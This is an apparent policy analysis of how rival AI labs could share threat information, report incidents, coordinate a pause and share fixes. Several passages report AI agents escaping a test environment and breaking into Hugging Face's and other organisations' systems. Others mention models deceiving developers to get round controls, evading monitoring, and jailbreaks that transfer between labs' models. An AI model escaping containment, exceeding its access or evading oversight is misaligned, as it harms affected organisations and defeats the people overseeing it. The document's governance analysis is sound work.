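Suppose three labs each investigate any group of linked accounts that sends more than a million similar prompts in a month. A developer that wants to copy their models opens accounts at all three and sends 600,000 prompts to each. Unless the labs compare records, none of them will notice, though together they have received 1.8 million. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that labs compare details such as the network addresses accounts connect from and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code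 computed from a text, so two labs with the same code can tell that they received the same prompt without showing each other what the customer wrote. If the copier rewords its prompts slightly, the codes no longer match, so labs would need other clues as well. They would also have to compare accounts that none of them yet suspects, which means giving competitors information about ordinary customers.

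Even after the labs identify a developer that is copying their models, one lab can't stop it by closing its accounts, because the developer can send more prompts to the other two labs. All three would have to refuse its business, and an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer can look like an illegal boycott.

The members seem to have stopped at about this point. Asked about distillation at the June hearing, Meserole said they had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify it. Because of the same concerns, they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". His written statement was milder, perhaps because the Forum has a policy against lobbying. In it he asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, and noted in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially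 valuable.

Just Security's article treats antitrust fears as a central reason labs do not cooperate more. Its authors have a stake in this view, since they developed a legislative proposal on the subject in 2025 and their institute supports a current bill to protect such cooperation. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also keep labs apart. Fear of antitrust law is also a convenient excuse, because it lets a company blame Congress. But the labs had strong commercial reasons to act together against the copiers, and still did not discuss it. That makes the legal explanation more believable here than it would be for a lab that kept quiet about its own accident.

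The sharing has not clearly worked, either. Meserole testified that American models had once been 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, has since said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its Kimi K3. Outsiders can't tell whether sharing information made much difference, because they don't know how much copying the labs prevented.

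Labs can also discuss distillation more easily than a dangerous model incident, because an attempt to copy a model suggests that it is worth copying, while reporting an escaped agent means admitting a failure, perhaps to competitors who will use the news against the lab. Toner told the senators that companies must not use worries about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public. She also wanted measures against distillation, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse, to help with other threats. By that standard, a system for comparing suspicious accounts would be more useful if labs could also use it to trace an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

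### Reports that governments require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to a public authority. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay". The EU deadlines in the table come from a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

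| | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |
| New York | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | January 2027 |
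| EU | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The July breach may not have triggered any of these duties. California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and not if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue over whether that exception applies. The EU's code covers cyberattacks by a model, but the AI Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and the model mainly responsible was a prototype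 that OpenAI never meant to release.

Even if all three duties had applied, the reports would not have warned other labs in time. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, the New York deadline would have been July 23, the EU's July 25 and California's August 4. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on July 21, so its rivals could read about it in the news before any report was due.

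Competitors have no right to see the reports. California exempts them from its public records law, though the state's emergency office can pass them to the governor, legislators and other government agencies. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. EU confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets. An agency that learned of an urgent danger could presumably warn other developers, but it would need staff who understood the report quickly and knew whom to call.

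The Forum wants reporting deadlines to leave companies enough time for a thorough analysis. This is reasonable when a regulator wants to know what caused an incident, since a company that has to explain it within hours may get it wrong. But a warning to rivals would be more useful as a rough account on the first day than as an accurate one two weeks later.

### The dispute over talking to METR

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The first reports alleged that they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributed these reports to *The Wall Street Journal*.

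Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He wrote on X that he was told he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported both his account and OpenAI's. The company said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out", and did not explain publicly what any of them had disclosed.

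The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press. They also dispute that the policies were clear, writing that OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation "in real time" and that Korbak did his best to follow them as they stood. Wang's part in the dispute seems to have had little to do with outside communication. She says she accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account, which she could still access after helping with recruitment, and reported it within minutes.

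Balesni's case is more relevant to what rival labs tell each other, because he was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable so that humans can monitor it. According to the letter, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

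Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing the messages and the rules that applied when the researchers sent them. OpenAI may well have had good grounds. A company that lets an evaluator see its internal records has to control what its staff pass on, especially when the records contain details of attacks or of another firm's systems. But the researchers' request that OpenAI clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations is sensible whoever is right. In an emergency, the first person to see that another lab is in danger will probably be a researcher or an engineer. If that person doesn't know whether they could be dismissed for warning the other lab, the warning will likely be delayed while they get legal advice.

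### Does the clearinghouses' secrecy suit AI?

The AI labs have copied the New York clearinghouse's secrecy about its members without its power to inspect them. Nothing the Forum has published suggests that it can demand a member's records or check whether what a member shares is complete. METR investigated the July breach at OpenAI's invitation. The dismissed researchers note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's, but this too is one company's offer, which it could withdraw.

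The clearinghouse's secrecy could protect depositors by preventing a run, even though it kept information from them. But most people in danger from an AI model can protect themselves only if they know about the danger. Once Hugging Face knew of the intrusion, it could replace the stolen credentials. Australia's government could not respond to the June incident at its Medicare statistics site for about three months because it didn't know about it.

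Some secrecy is still justified. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on others, so publishing it before those companies have a defence would help attackers. A developer distilling a model could avoid detection if it knew which patterns give it away. Labs will also speak more freely to a small group that has promised confidentiality. These are reasons to withhold technical details, usually for a limited time, but not to withhold the fact that an incident has happened, the kind of system involved, or a warning that particular organisations should check their records.

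There are also drawbacks when only the labs are well informed. Meserole told Congress that models' skill at hacking had been visibly growing for years and should not have surprised anyone, yet policymakers knew relatively little about it. By then the Forum's members had been able to discuss such capabilities privately for more than a year. The Forum also publishes reports, so it was not keeping the whole subject secret, but its members' knowledge evidently did not reach the people who might have prepared for the consequences.

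Like the clearinghouse, the Forum could publish combined figures, reporting how many warnings its members exchanged each quarter, how many hours the typical warning took to arrive, and how often a recipient changed something as a result. Attackers would learn almost nothing from these figures, but the public could judge for the first time whether the channel would help in an emergency.

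## Would rival labs stop together?

By December 5, 2026, no two frontier labs had announced a joint pause, although the heads of four had endorsed a slower pace of development. Anthropic had also said it would expect to stop if it could verify that its rivals had stopped too.

### The coordinated pausing scheme

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers it the most developed proposal for a pause and summarises its steps:

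1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further work on it.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the dangerous capability and find ways to make it safer.
5. Work resumes once the models meet defined safety thresholds.

In August OpenAI took some of these steps alone when it delayed Astra over its possible hacking ability. Under the scheme it would also have warned other developers, who would have stopped work on similar models. There is no public sign that any of them stopped work.

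The scheme fits the July breach less well. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. The danger was that they left the test environment, and a hacking score would not have shown that. OpenAI did not begin the final shutdown until July 19, so other labs would probably have received a warning about a week after the agents got into Hugging Face. To work in emergencies, the rule would have to count an escape as a failure, whatever the model scored.

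Alaga and Schuett described several versions. In the loosest, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure pushes it to. In a stricter version, the labs sign an agreement to pause together. In another, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests all the labs' models and tells them when to stop. The labs promise nothing to each other directly, but one lab's failed test still halts work at another. Felstead finds that the more binding versions carry more legal risk.

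A shared auditor would also help with a weakness in the first step. A lab that tests its own models has a reason not to test very hard, because it knows that a failure will stop its work. The warning to other labs creates a different temptation, since a lab that has fallen behind might welcome a failure in the leader's models if it could argue that its own were not "similar". *Response to "Coordinated pausing"*, a blog post on the proposal, adds that developers worried about falling behind will need a clear reason to accept the disadvantages of pausing, and that the paper leaves important questions about feasibility open.

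### Why each lab would continue

A simple game illustrates the difficulty the scheme faces. Two labs learn of a danger, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pause. The numbers are invented and represent everything a lab cares about, including its profits and its own safety. Lab A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B pauses | Lab B continues |
|---|---|---|
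| Lab A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Lab B pauses, Lab A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If Lab B continues, Lab A gets 0 by pausing and 2 by continuing. Lab A does better by continuing whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both continue and get 2 each, when they would have got 3 each by both pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios saw the labs' position.

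The labs might do better if they expect to face the same choice many times. Suppose each lab pauses as long as the other always has, and continues for good once the other cheats. Let *w* be the weight a lab gives to the next round compared with the present one. If both keep pausing, each lab's total is

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A lab that cheats gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, which adds up to

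4 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 4 + 2*w* / (1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that pausing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*w*, or *w* ≥ ½. A lab that cheats gains 1 now but loses 1 in every later round, so a lab that cares enough about later rounds will not cheat. Even then, the labs may not pause, because if each expects the other to continue, both will continue in every round.

Bankers settled their accounts every morning, so they could be confident of meeting again. AI labs may put less weight on the next round. A lab that expects AI to design its own successors soon may think that a lead gained this year will decide the whole contest. Slow detection also raises the *w* needed for pausing to last. If a lab can cheat for two rounds before anyone notices, it collects 4 twice, and *w* has to be at least 0.71.

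Penalising any lab that continues can also sustain a pause. A penalty above 1 stops a lab from cheating a rival that has paused, because continuing then yields 4 minus the penalty, which is less than the 3 it gets by pausing. But a lab that expects its rival to continue gets 0 by pausing and 2 minus the penalty by continuing, so the penalty has to be above 2 to make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. These figures assume that every breach is detected. If only one in four is detected, that second threshold rises from 2 to 8.

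A lab gains little ground in three days, so continuing alone during an emergency might be worth 2.5 instead of 4. Each lab would then prefer to pause if it believed that the other had paused, and neither would need the threat of a penalty. Each would still need good evidence that the other had stopped.

### A third lab that never agreed

Now add Lab C, which never agreed to pause and always continues. Assume it takes customers from, and gains ground on, only the labs that have paused. How much it gains depends mainly on how close behind it is and how long the pause lasts.

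| Loss to Lab C for each lab that pauses | Result if A and B both pause | Result if A and B both continue | Weight on the future needed to sustain the pause | Penalty needed to make pausing always better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 each | 2 each | 0.5 | Above 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 each | 2 each | 0.75 | Above 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 each | 2 each | Impossible | Above 3.5 |

The agreement is worth having only if the loss is below 1. With a loss of 0.5, it is still worthwhile but harder to keep. With a loss of 1.5, Labs A and B do better if they both ignore the danger. A large enough penalty could still force them to pause, but they would have no reason to agree to it.

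The game includes only the labs, not victims such as Hugging Face or the wider public. A pause that leaves Labs A and B worse off could still be good for the public, which is one argument for letting a government impose it.

### What the labs have said

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants before it builds more powerful models. It dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. Its position matches that of the lab in the game that refuses to accept a payoff of 0 while its rival gets 4.

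On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios. Felstead reports that it wanted several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. Anthropic wrote that if such checks existed and other leading developers stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", which is a forecast rather than a commitment.

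The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed on July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. In it, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. One policy advocate told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party, and did not want a pause.

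OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The early signers included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passed on in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was the one conspicuous absence.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on September 12. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like July's could take over the entire internet. He wanted labs to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could catch up, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". His plan has three steps:

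1. Each lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first.

Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) gives the times of the replies to Amodei, who published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk answered about an hour later with "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. He said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according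 to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

Within nine hours, four competitors had publicly agreed on a direction, but none had named an activity it would stop, or a date. That night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the appeal had been an attempt to capture the regulators or an election stunt. Sacks opposes slowing down, but his challenge was a fair test of what the labs meant.

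The White House did not ask the labs to slow down. On September 29 six companies signed its accord on "super intelligence", which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

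In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He prefers legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. His opposition to a pause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's interest in a verified pause five months earlier. But it does not necessarily rule out a joint pause in an emergency, since a lab can stop one kind of test for three days without stopping AI development.

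None of these statements led to a publicly known joint pause. OpenAI paused training in July and September on its own. The US government also held back models from two labs over the summer, without any agreement between the companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials then made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions show that the government can stop an American lab's model, which no other lab can do.

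### Measuring progress for pacing

OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to discuss what a limit on progress would measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 is roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among eight possible next words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

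Each lab would adopt the same limits and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, although he recognised that they helped competitors see more clearly where the company stood.

Anthropic replied on December 4. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's figures in return but thought loss inadequate as the only limit. It misses whatever a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his examples from OpenAI's older models:

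| Model | Loss | Anthropic's score for overall capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1's | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o's | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that a lab could easily get around the limit by changing its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Labs might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that ignore what people intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would also measure a model's finished ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how far AI speeds up AI research.

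This debate is about pacing, and better measures of pacing would not help much in an emergency. In July, OpenAI's rivals could not have learned from any loss figure that a test environment was leaking, or when they could safely restart their own tests. But both labs shared information that competitors can use, hoping to get some in return. To verify a joint pause, they would have to share such information much faster.

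### Could anyone enforce a pause?

Clearinghouses could enforce their rules because they could inspect members and expel them. AI labs have so far built only part of what inspection would require.

| | New York's clearinghouse banks | AI labs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could start joint action | The members, by vote | No one |
| Who could inspect | A committee, whenever it saw fit | Evaluators, where a lab has invited them |
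| What a member could lose by defecting | Daily clearing, and often its depositors' trust | Some reputation, and perhaps warnings from other labs |
| How the group knew it could return to normal | The premium on currency fell to zero | No agreed signal |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the closest thing the labs have to clearinghouse examiners. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Anthropic planned to give the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that they will come from several organisations, verify its safety practices and report incidents. They had started work by November. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but they are more like Chicago's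 clearinghouse examiner, who saw everything and told rival bankers very little. The examiner, however, worked for the clearinghouse, whereas the evaluators depend on an invitation from the company they inspect.

Secrecy limits what evaluators can pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so a competitor could not have checked the reasoning.

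Verifying a joint pause should require less disclosure. Rivals would need to know only whether a lab had stopped a particular kind of work, not how a model was trained or how capable it was. An evaluator could answer yes or no. To be confident of the answer, the evaluator would need access at any time to a complete list of the jobs running on the lab's computers. Total computing use would not be enough, because a lab that stopped one job would probably use the machines for another. Even an honest lab might say it had stopped and be mistaken, as OpenAI was in July.

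Expulsion could ruin a bank, but it is a much weaker threat for labs. The Frontier Model Forum is the only obvious body that could expel a lab, and an expelled lab would lose the Forum's warnings about threats and some of its own standing. SpaceXAI competes at the frontier without being a member. In the game, this penalty looks well below 2.

Labs could try to create a bigger penalty for breaking a pause. The clearinghouse took collateral before it lent, and a lab could likewise put down a deposit that it would forfeit if an evaluator caught it cheating. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to companies of this size, and somebody would still have to rule on disputed cases. A government can impose heavier penalties, as one showed in the summer, but then the labs would be obeying an order instead of keeping an agreement.

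In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for pacing, his company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown tends to benefit whichever company is ahead. The Pujo Committee had the same worry about bankers who judged their competitors' requests for help.

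### Who would start a pause, and who would end it?

Anthropic acknowledged in June that no institution has both the authority and the technical ability to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy. Several people could make that decision in an emergency, but each would pose a different problem.

The lab that has had the incident will usually know the most about it, and know it first. But it may hesitate to admit what happened, and rivals may suspect it of exaggerating to make them stop too. A vote among the labs would give each a say, but every voter would have a commercial interest in the result. A shared auditor would be more neutral, but the labs would need to have already given it access and agreed to follow its instructions. The government could act without the labs' consent, though officials would depend on the labs or an evaluator to explain the danger.

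As a practical compromise, any member could call for a stop of, say, 72 hours, which would lapse unless the auditor confirmed the danger. A false alarm would then delay everyone by three days at most, and the others would know who had raised it. The labs would have to define beforehand which activities they could stop, narrowly enough that staff at another company could act on the call over a weekend.

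Ending the pause could be harder than starting it, as the New York Stock Exchange found in 1914. The labs would have no currency premium to guide them, but they could adapt OpenAI's September procedure of closing the gap and then attacking its own system again. In a joint pause, an outside team could run those attacks at each lab. A lab that passed could restart without waiting for the slowest, which would also reward quick repairs.

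### Labs outside the agreement

Outsiders could spoil a pause by catching up, or by causing the very accident that the others had stopped to prevent.

Amodei accepts that the first problem limits how long American labs can slow down. If they give up more than their lead over China, he argues, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In June, Meserole put the American lead over foreign models at four to six months. Even if all progress halted, a three-day stop would use up less than 3% of a four-month lead, and a three-week stop about a sixth. Competition with China is therefore a serious objection to pacing but a weak one to a short joint pause, though it becomes stronger if emergencies are frequent.

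Chinese labs have not offered to take part, and in September Berkowitz found nobody in China having a similar change of heart. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post, argues that they might still accept a delay of a few weeks, because it could set them back less than the leading American labs, especially if the deal left them room to catch up. The post compares this to the SALT arms talks, in which the Soviet Union, slightly behind in delivery systems, preferred a freeze to a race it could lose badly. The argument may hold for a slower schedule for new models, which everyone could plan for, but in an emergency a lab that is behind has an obvious reason to keep working while the leaders are idle.

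Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects it to be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. According to ABC News, he likens such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. He has not proposed that the two countries' labs stop together after an incident.

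Developers of open-weight models can hold back their next model, but they cannot pause the copies that people have already downloaded. If one of those copies is the danger, a joint pause by the frontier labs will not remove it. Defenders may also want these models to stay available in a crisis. Hugging Face, for example, relied on one to analyse the July attack.

SpaceXAI is an easier case, since it is an American company and Musk has endorsed pacing. But he has not agreed to stop anything, and a joint pause that began with a message to the Forum's six members would leave his company out.

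In September 2026, during a Chinese state visit, the White House announced steps to set up what Amodei calls an "incident reporting hotline" between the two countries. A hotline can carry a warning but cannot verify that anyone has stopped. A warning to a Chinese lab about an incident like July's would probably take at least three steps: the American lab would tell the US government, the US government would tell the Chinese government, and the Chinese government would decide whether to tell the lab.

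## Can rival labs share fixes?

A joint pause gives labs time to fix the problem that caused it. They could share some fixes within hours, but a fix to a model's behaviour usually has to be remade for each model. There is no public evidence that one frontier lab has ever shared a fix with another in an emergency.

### What counts as a fix

The flaw that let OpenAI's agents out in July was in JFrog's software, and one patch fixed it for everyone who ran that software. But when a model behaves dangerously, nobody can identify a faulty line of code to patch. Developers usually put controls around the model, and retrain it if they have time.

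| Fix | What it does | Could a rival use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program checks what goes into or comes out of a model and blocks what looks dangerous | Often, after adjustment and testing |
| Detection rule | Describes signs of trouble that a lab can search its records for | Yes, if its records hold the same details |
| Revoked access | Closes an account, cancels a password or takes a tool away from a model | Each lab has to act for itself, but can work from another's list |
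| Retraining | Changes the model's own parameters | The parameters, no; the training examples, perhaps |
| Lent staff | Adds people who can investigate or repair | Yes, if the borrower lets them see enough |
| Lent computing power | Runs extra monitoring, tests or retraining | Yes, for most jobs, after some setting up |

Detection rules are the easiest fixes to share, since a lab can send one in a message. A filter that reads plain text could in principle work with any model, but the lab that built it has tuned it to its own customers. Suppose it wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000 there. At a rival with many more security researchers among its customers, it might block one in 50, and some of the blocked customers would be defending themselves against the same incident.

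Labs also structure the instructions to their models differently. For this reason, OpenAI (2025) had to leave out tests that used developers' instructions when it ran its safety tests on Anthropic's models. A filter that relied on such instructions would need rewriting before it worked at the other lab.

Retraining is the fix that depends most on the individual model. Each parameter is a number whose effect depends on all the others, so a lab can't paste a rival's corrected parameters into its own model. It could use the rival's training examples, but they would reveal something about how the rival trains, and the lab would still have to test the retrained model.

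None of these fixes reliably reaches an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. As Just Security points out, filters and monitors protect only models that people use through a provider, and anyone with a copy of the parameters can cheaply undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

### Do the same weaknesses recur?

Different labs' models tend to have the same kinds of weakness, but a prompt that makes one model fail may not make another fail. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreaks developed against one model also worked on models with different designs. However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that even models with the same training can fail on different prompts. A warning is therefore worth sending to every lab, but each lab has to check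 that a fix works on its own models.

OpenAI's 2025 tests illustrate the danger of skipping that check. Its testers had found conversations that made OpenAI's own models break their instructions, and they replayed them word for word to Anthropic's. The Claude models resisted better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had expected this because the conversations targeted its own models, and it warned that other models might have weaknesses the test did not look for. A lab that tests its models only against a rival's examples could easily conclude too soon that they are safe.

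Accidents with agents have also recurred, but for different reasons. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment, whereas the Anthropic and Meta models were mistakenly run in environments without proper isolation. JFrog's patch would not have helped where proper isolation was missing.

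### The domain name flaw of 2008

Competing technology companies have fixed serious shared flaws together before. One was in the domain name system, which looks up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. In early 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could get many of the servers that do this to store a false address, and so send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. The flaw was in the system's design, so rival companies' products shared it.

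Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, a veteran developer of the most widely used server software, about the flaw. On March 31, sixteen engineers met at Microsoft's headquarters to agree on a repair. Microsoft, Cisco and other makers released patches together on July 8, 99 days after the meeting, and the group had kept the flaw secret until then.

Each company could build the repair into its own product. A server had been matching answers to questions mainly by a number with 65,536 possible values, which an attacker might eventually guess. The patched servers also sent each question from a randomly chosen port, a numbered channel for network traffic, which multiplied the possibilities by up to about 64,000. The patch also didn't reveal the flaw, since anyone who studied it would see only extra randomness. AI labs might look for fixes that similarly hide the flaw, because attackers can learn where to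 look from a filter that blocks something very specific.

The group left out the internet providers that had to install the patches. The providers learned of the danger on July 8 with everyone else, and Kaminsky asked them to act without a full explanation, which he planned to give at a conference on August 6. Some security researchers doubted that he had found anything new, so he briefed a few of them privately. On July 21, after another researcher publicly guessed at the flaw, a company whose staff Kaminsky had briefed published the details by mistake. Attack code appeared within two days, and by the end of the month attackers had misdirected some AT&T customers. Apple did not release its patch until July 31.

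If a lab asked its rivals to install a filter without saying why, they would probably have the same doubts, and the lab would have to decide whom to trust with the explanation.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws that let one program extract another's secret data from traces of that work. Jann Horn, a researcher at Google, reported his findings to the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, and other researchers found the flaws independently. Over the next few months, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and some developers of the Linux operating system also learned of the flaws. The group planned to disclose them publicly on January 9, 2018.

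The secret held for seven months, but Linux developers work in the open and could not hide the repair. On December 26 an AMD engineer asked them to exempt AMD's processors from a change that would slow computers down, and explained what kind of attack AMD's chips already resisted. AMD reasonably did not want its products slowed by the fix for a competitor's flaw, but the message was a strong clue to what that flaw was. The Register, a technology news site, pieced together much of the story on January 2, and the companies published their findings the next day.

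Many organisations that needed to know had heard nothing. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo and Alibaba. Smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system, also learned from the news.

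Intel's updates to fix the flaw made some computers restart without warning, and on January 22 the company asked customers to stop installing them. Later that year Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, complained that Intel had kept the companies that distribute Linux from talking to each other, so they had to develop fixes separately. Secrecy had limited how many people could exploit the flaw, but also how many could find mistakes in the fix.

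Both groups could take months because, as far as anyone knew, nobody was using the flaws yet. Their experience is a better guide to a case like Astra, where a lab discovers a dangerous ability before anyone is harmed, than to the weekend when OpenAI's agents were already inside Hugging Face.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each tested the safety of the other's publicly released models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models kept to their original instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic's models also refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models and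 found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to misuse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

The two labs shared access to their models and test results, but not fixes. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found mostly matched work it was already doing, and it had launched a newer model, GPT-5, before the results came out on August 27. Each company then improved its own models using its own methods.

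The exercise could still be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face lost time in July because commercial models refused to help it analyse an attack, and the 2025 tests showed that two rivals can agree to lower such barriers for each other. Under the same arrangement, a competitor could test a lab's repaired model before the lab puts it back into service. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought standard tools would make the next round easier, and labs would do better to build those tools before an emergency.

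### Mythos Preview goes to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from general release. According to Just Security, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of trusted partners, who used the model to strengthen their defences. The programme, called Project Glasswing, offered up to $100 million of free use. The launch partners included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which develop their own models, but OpenAI was not among them.

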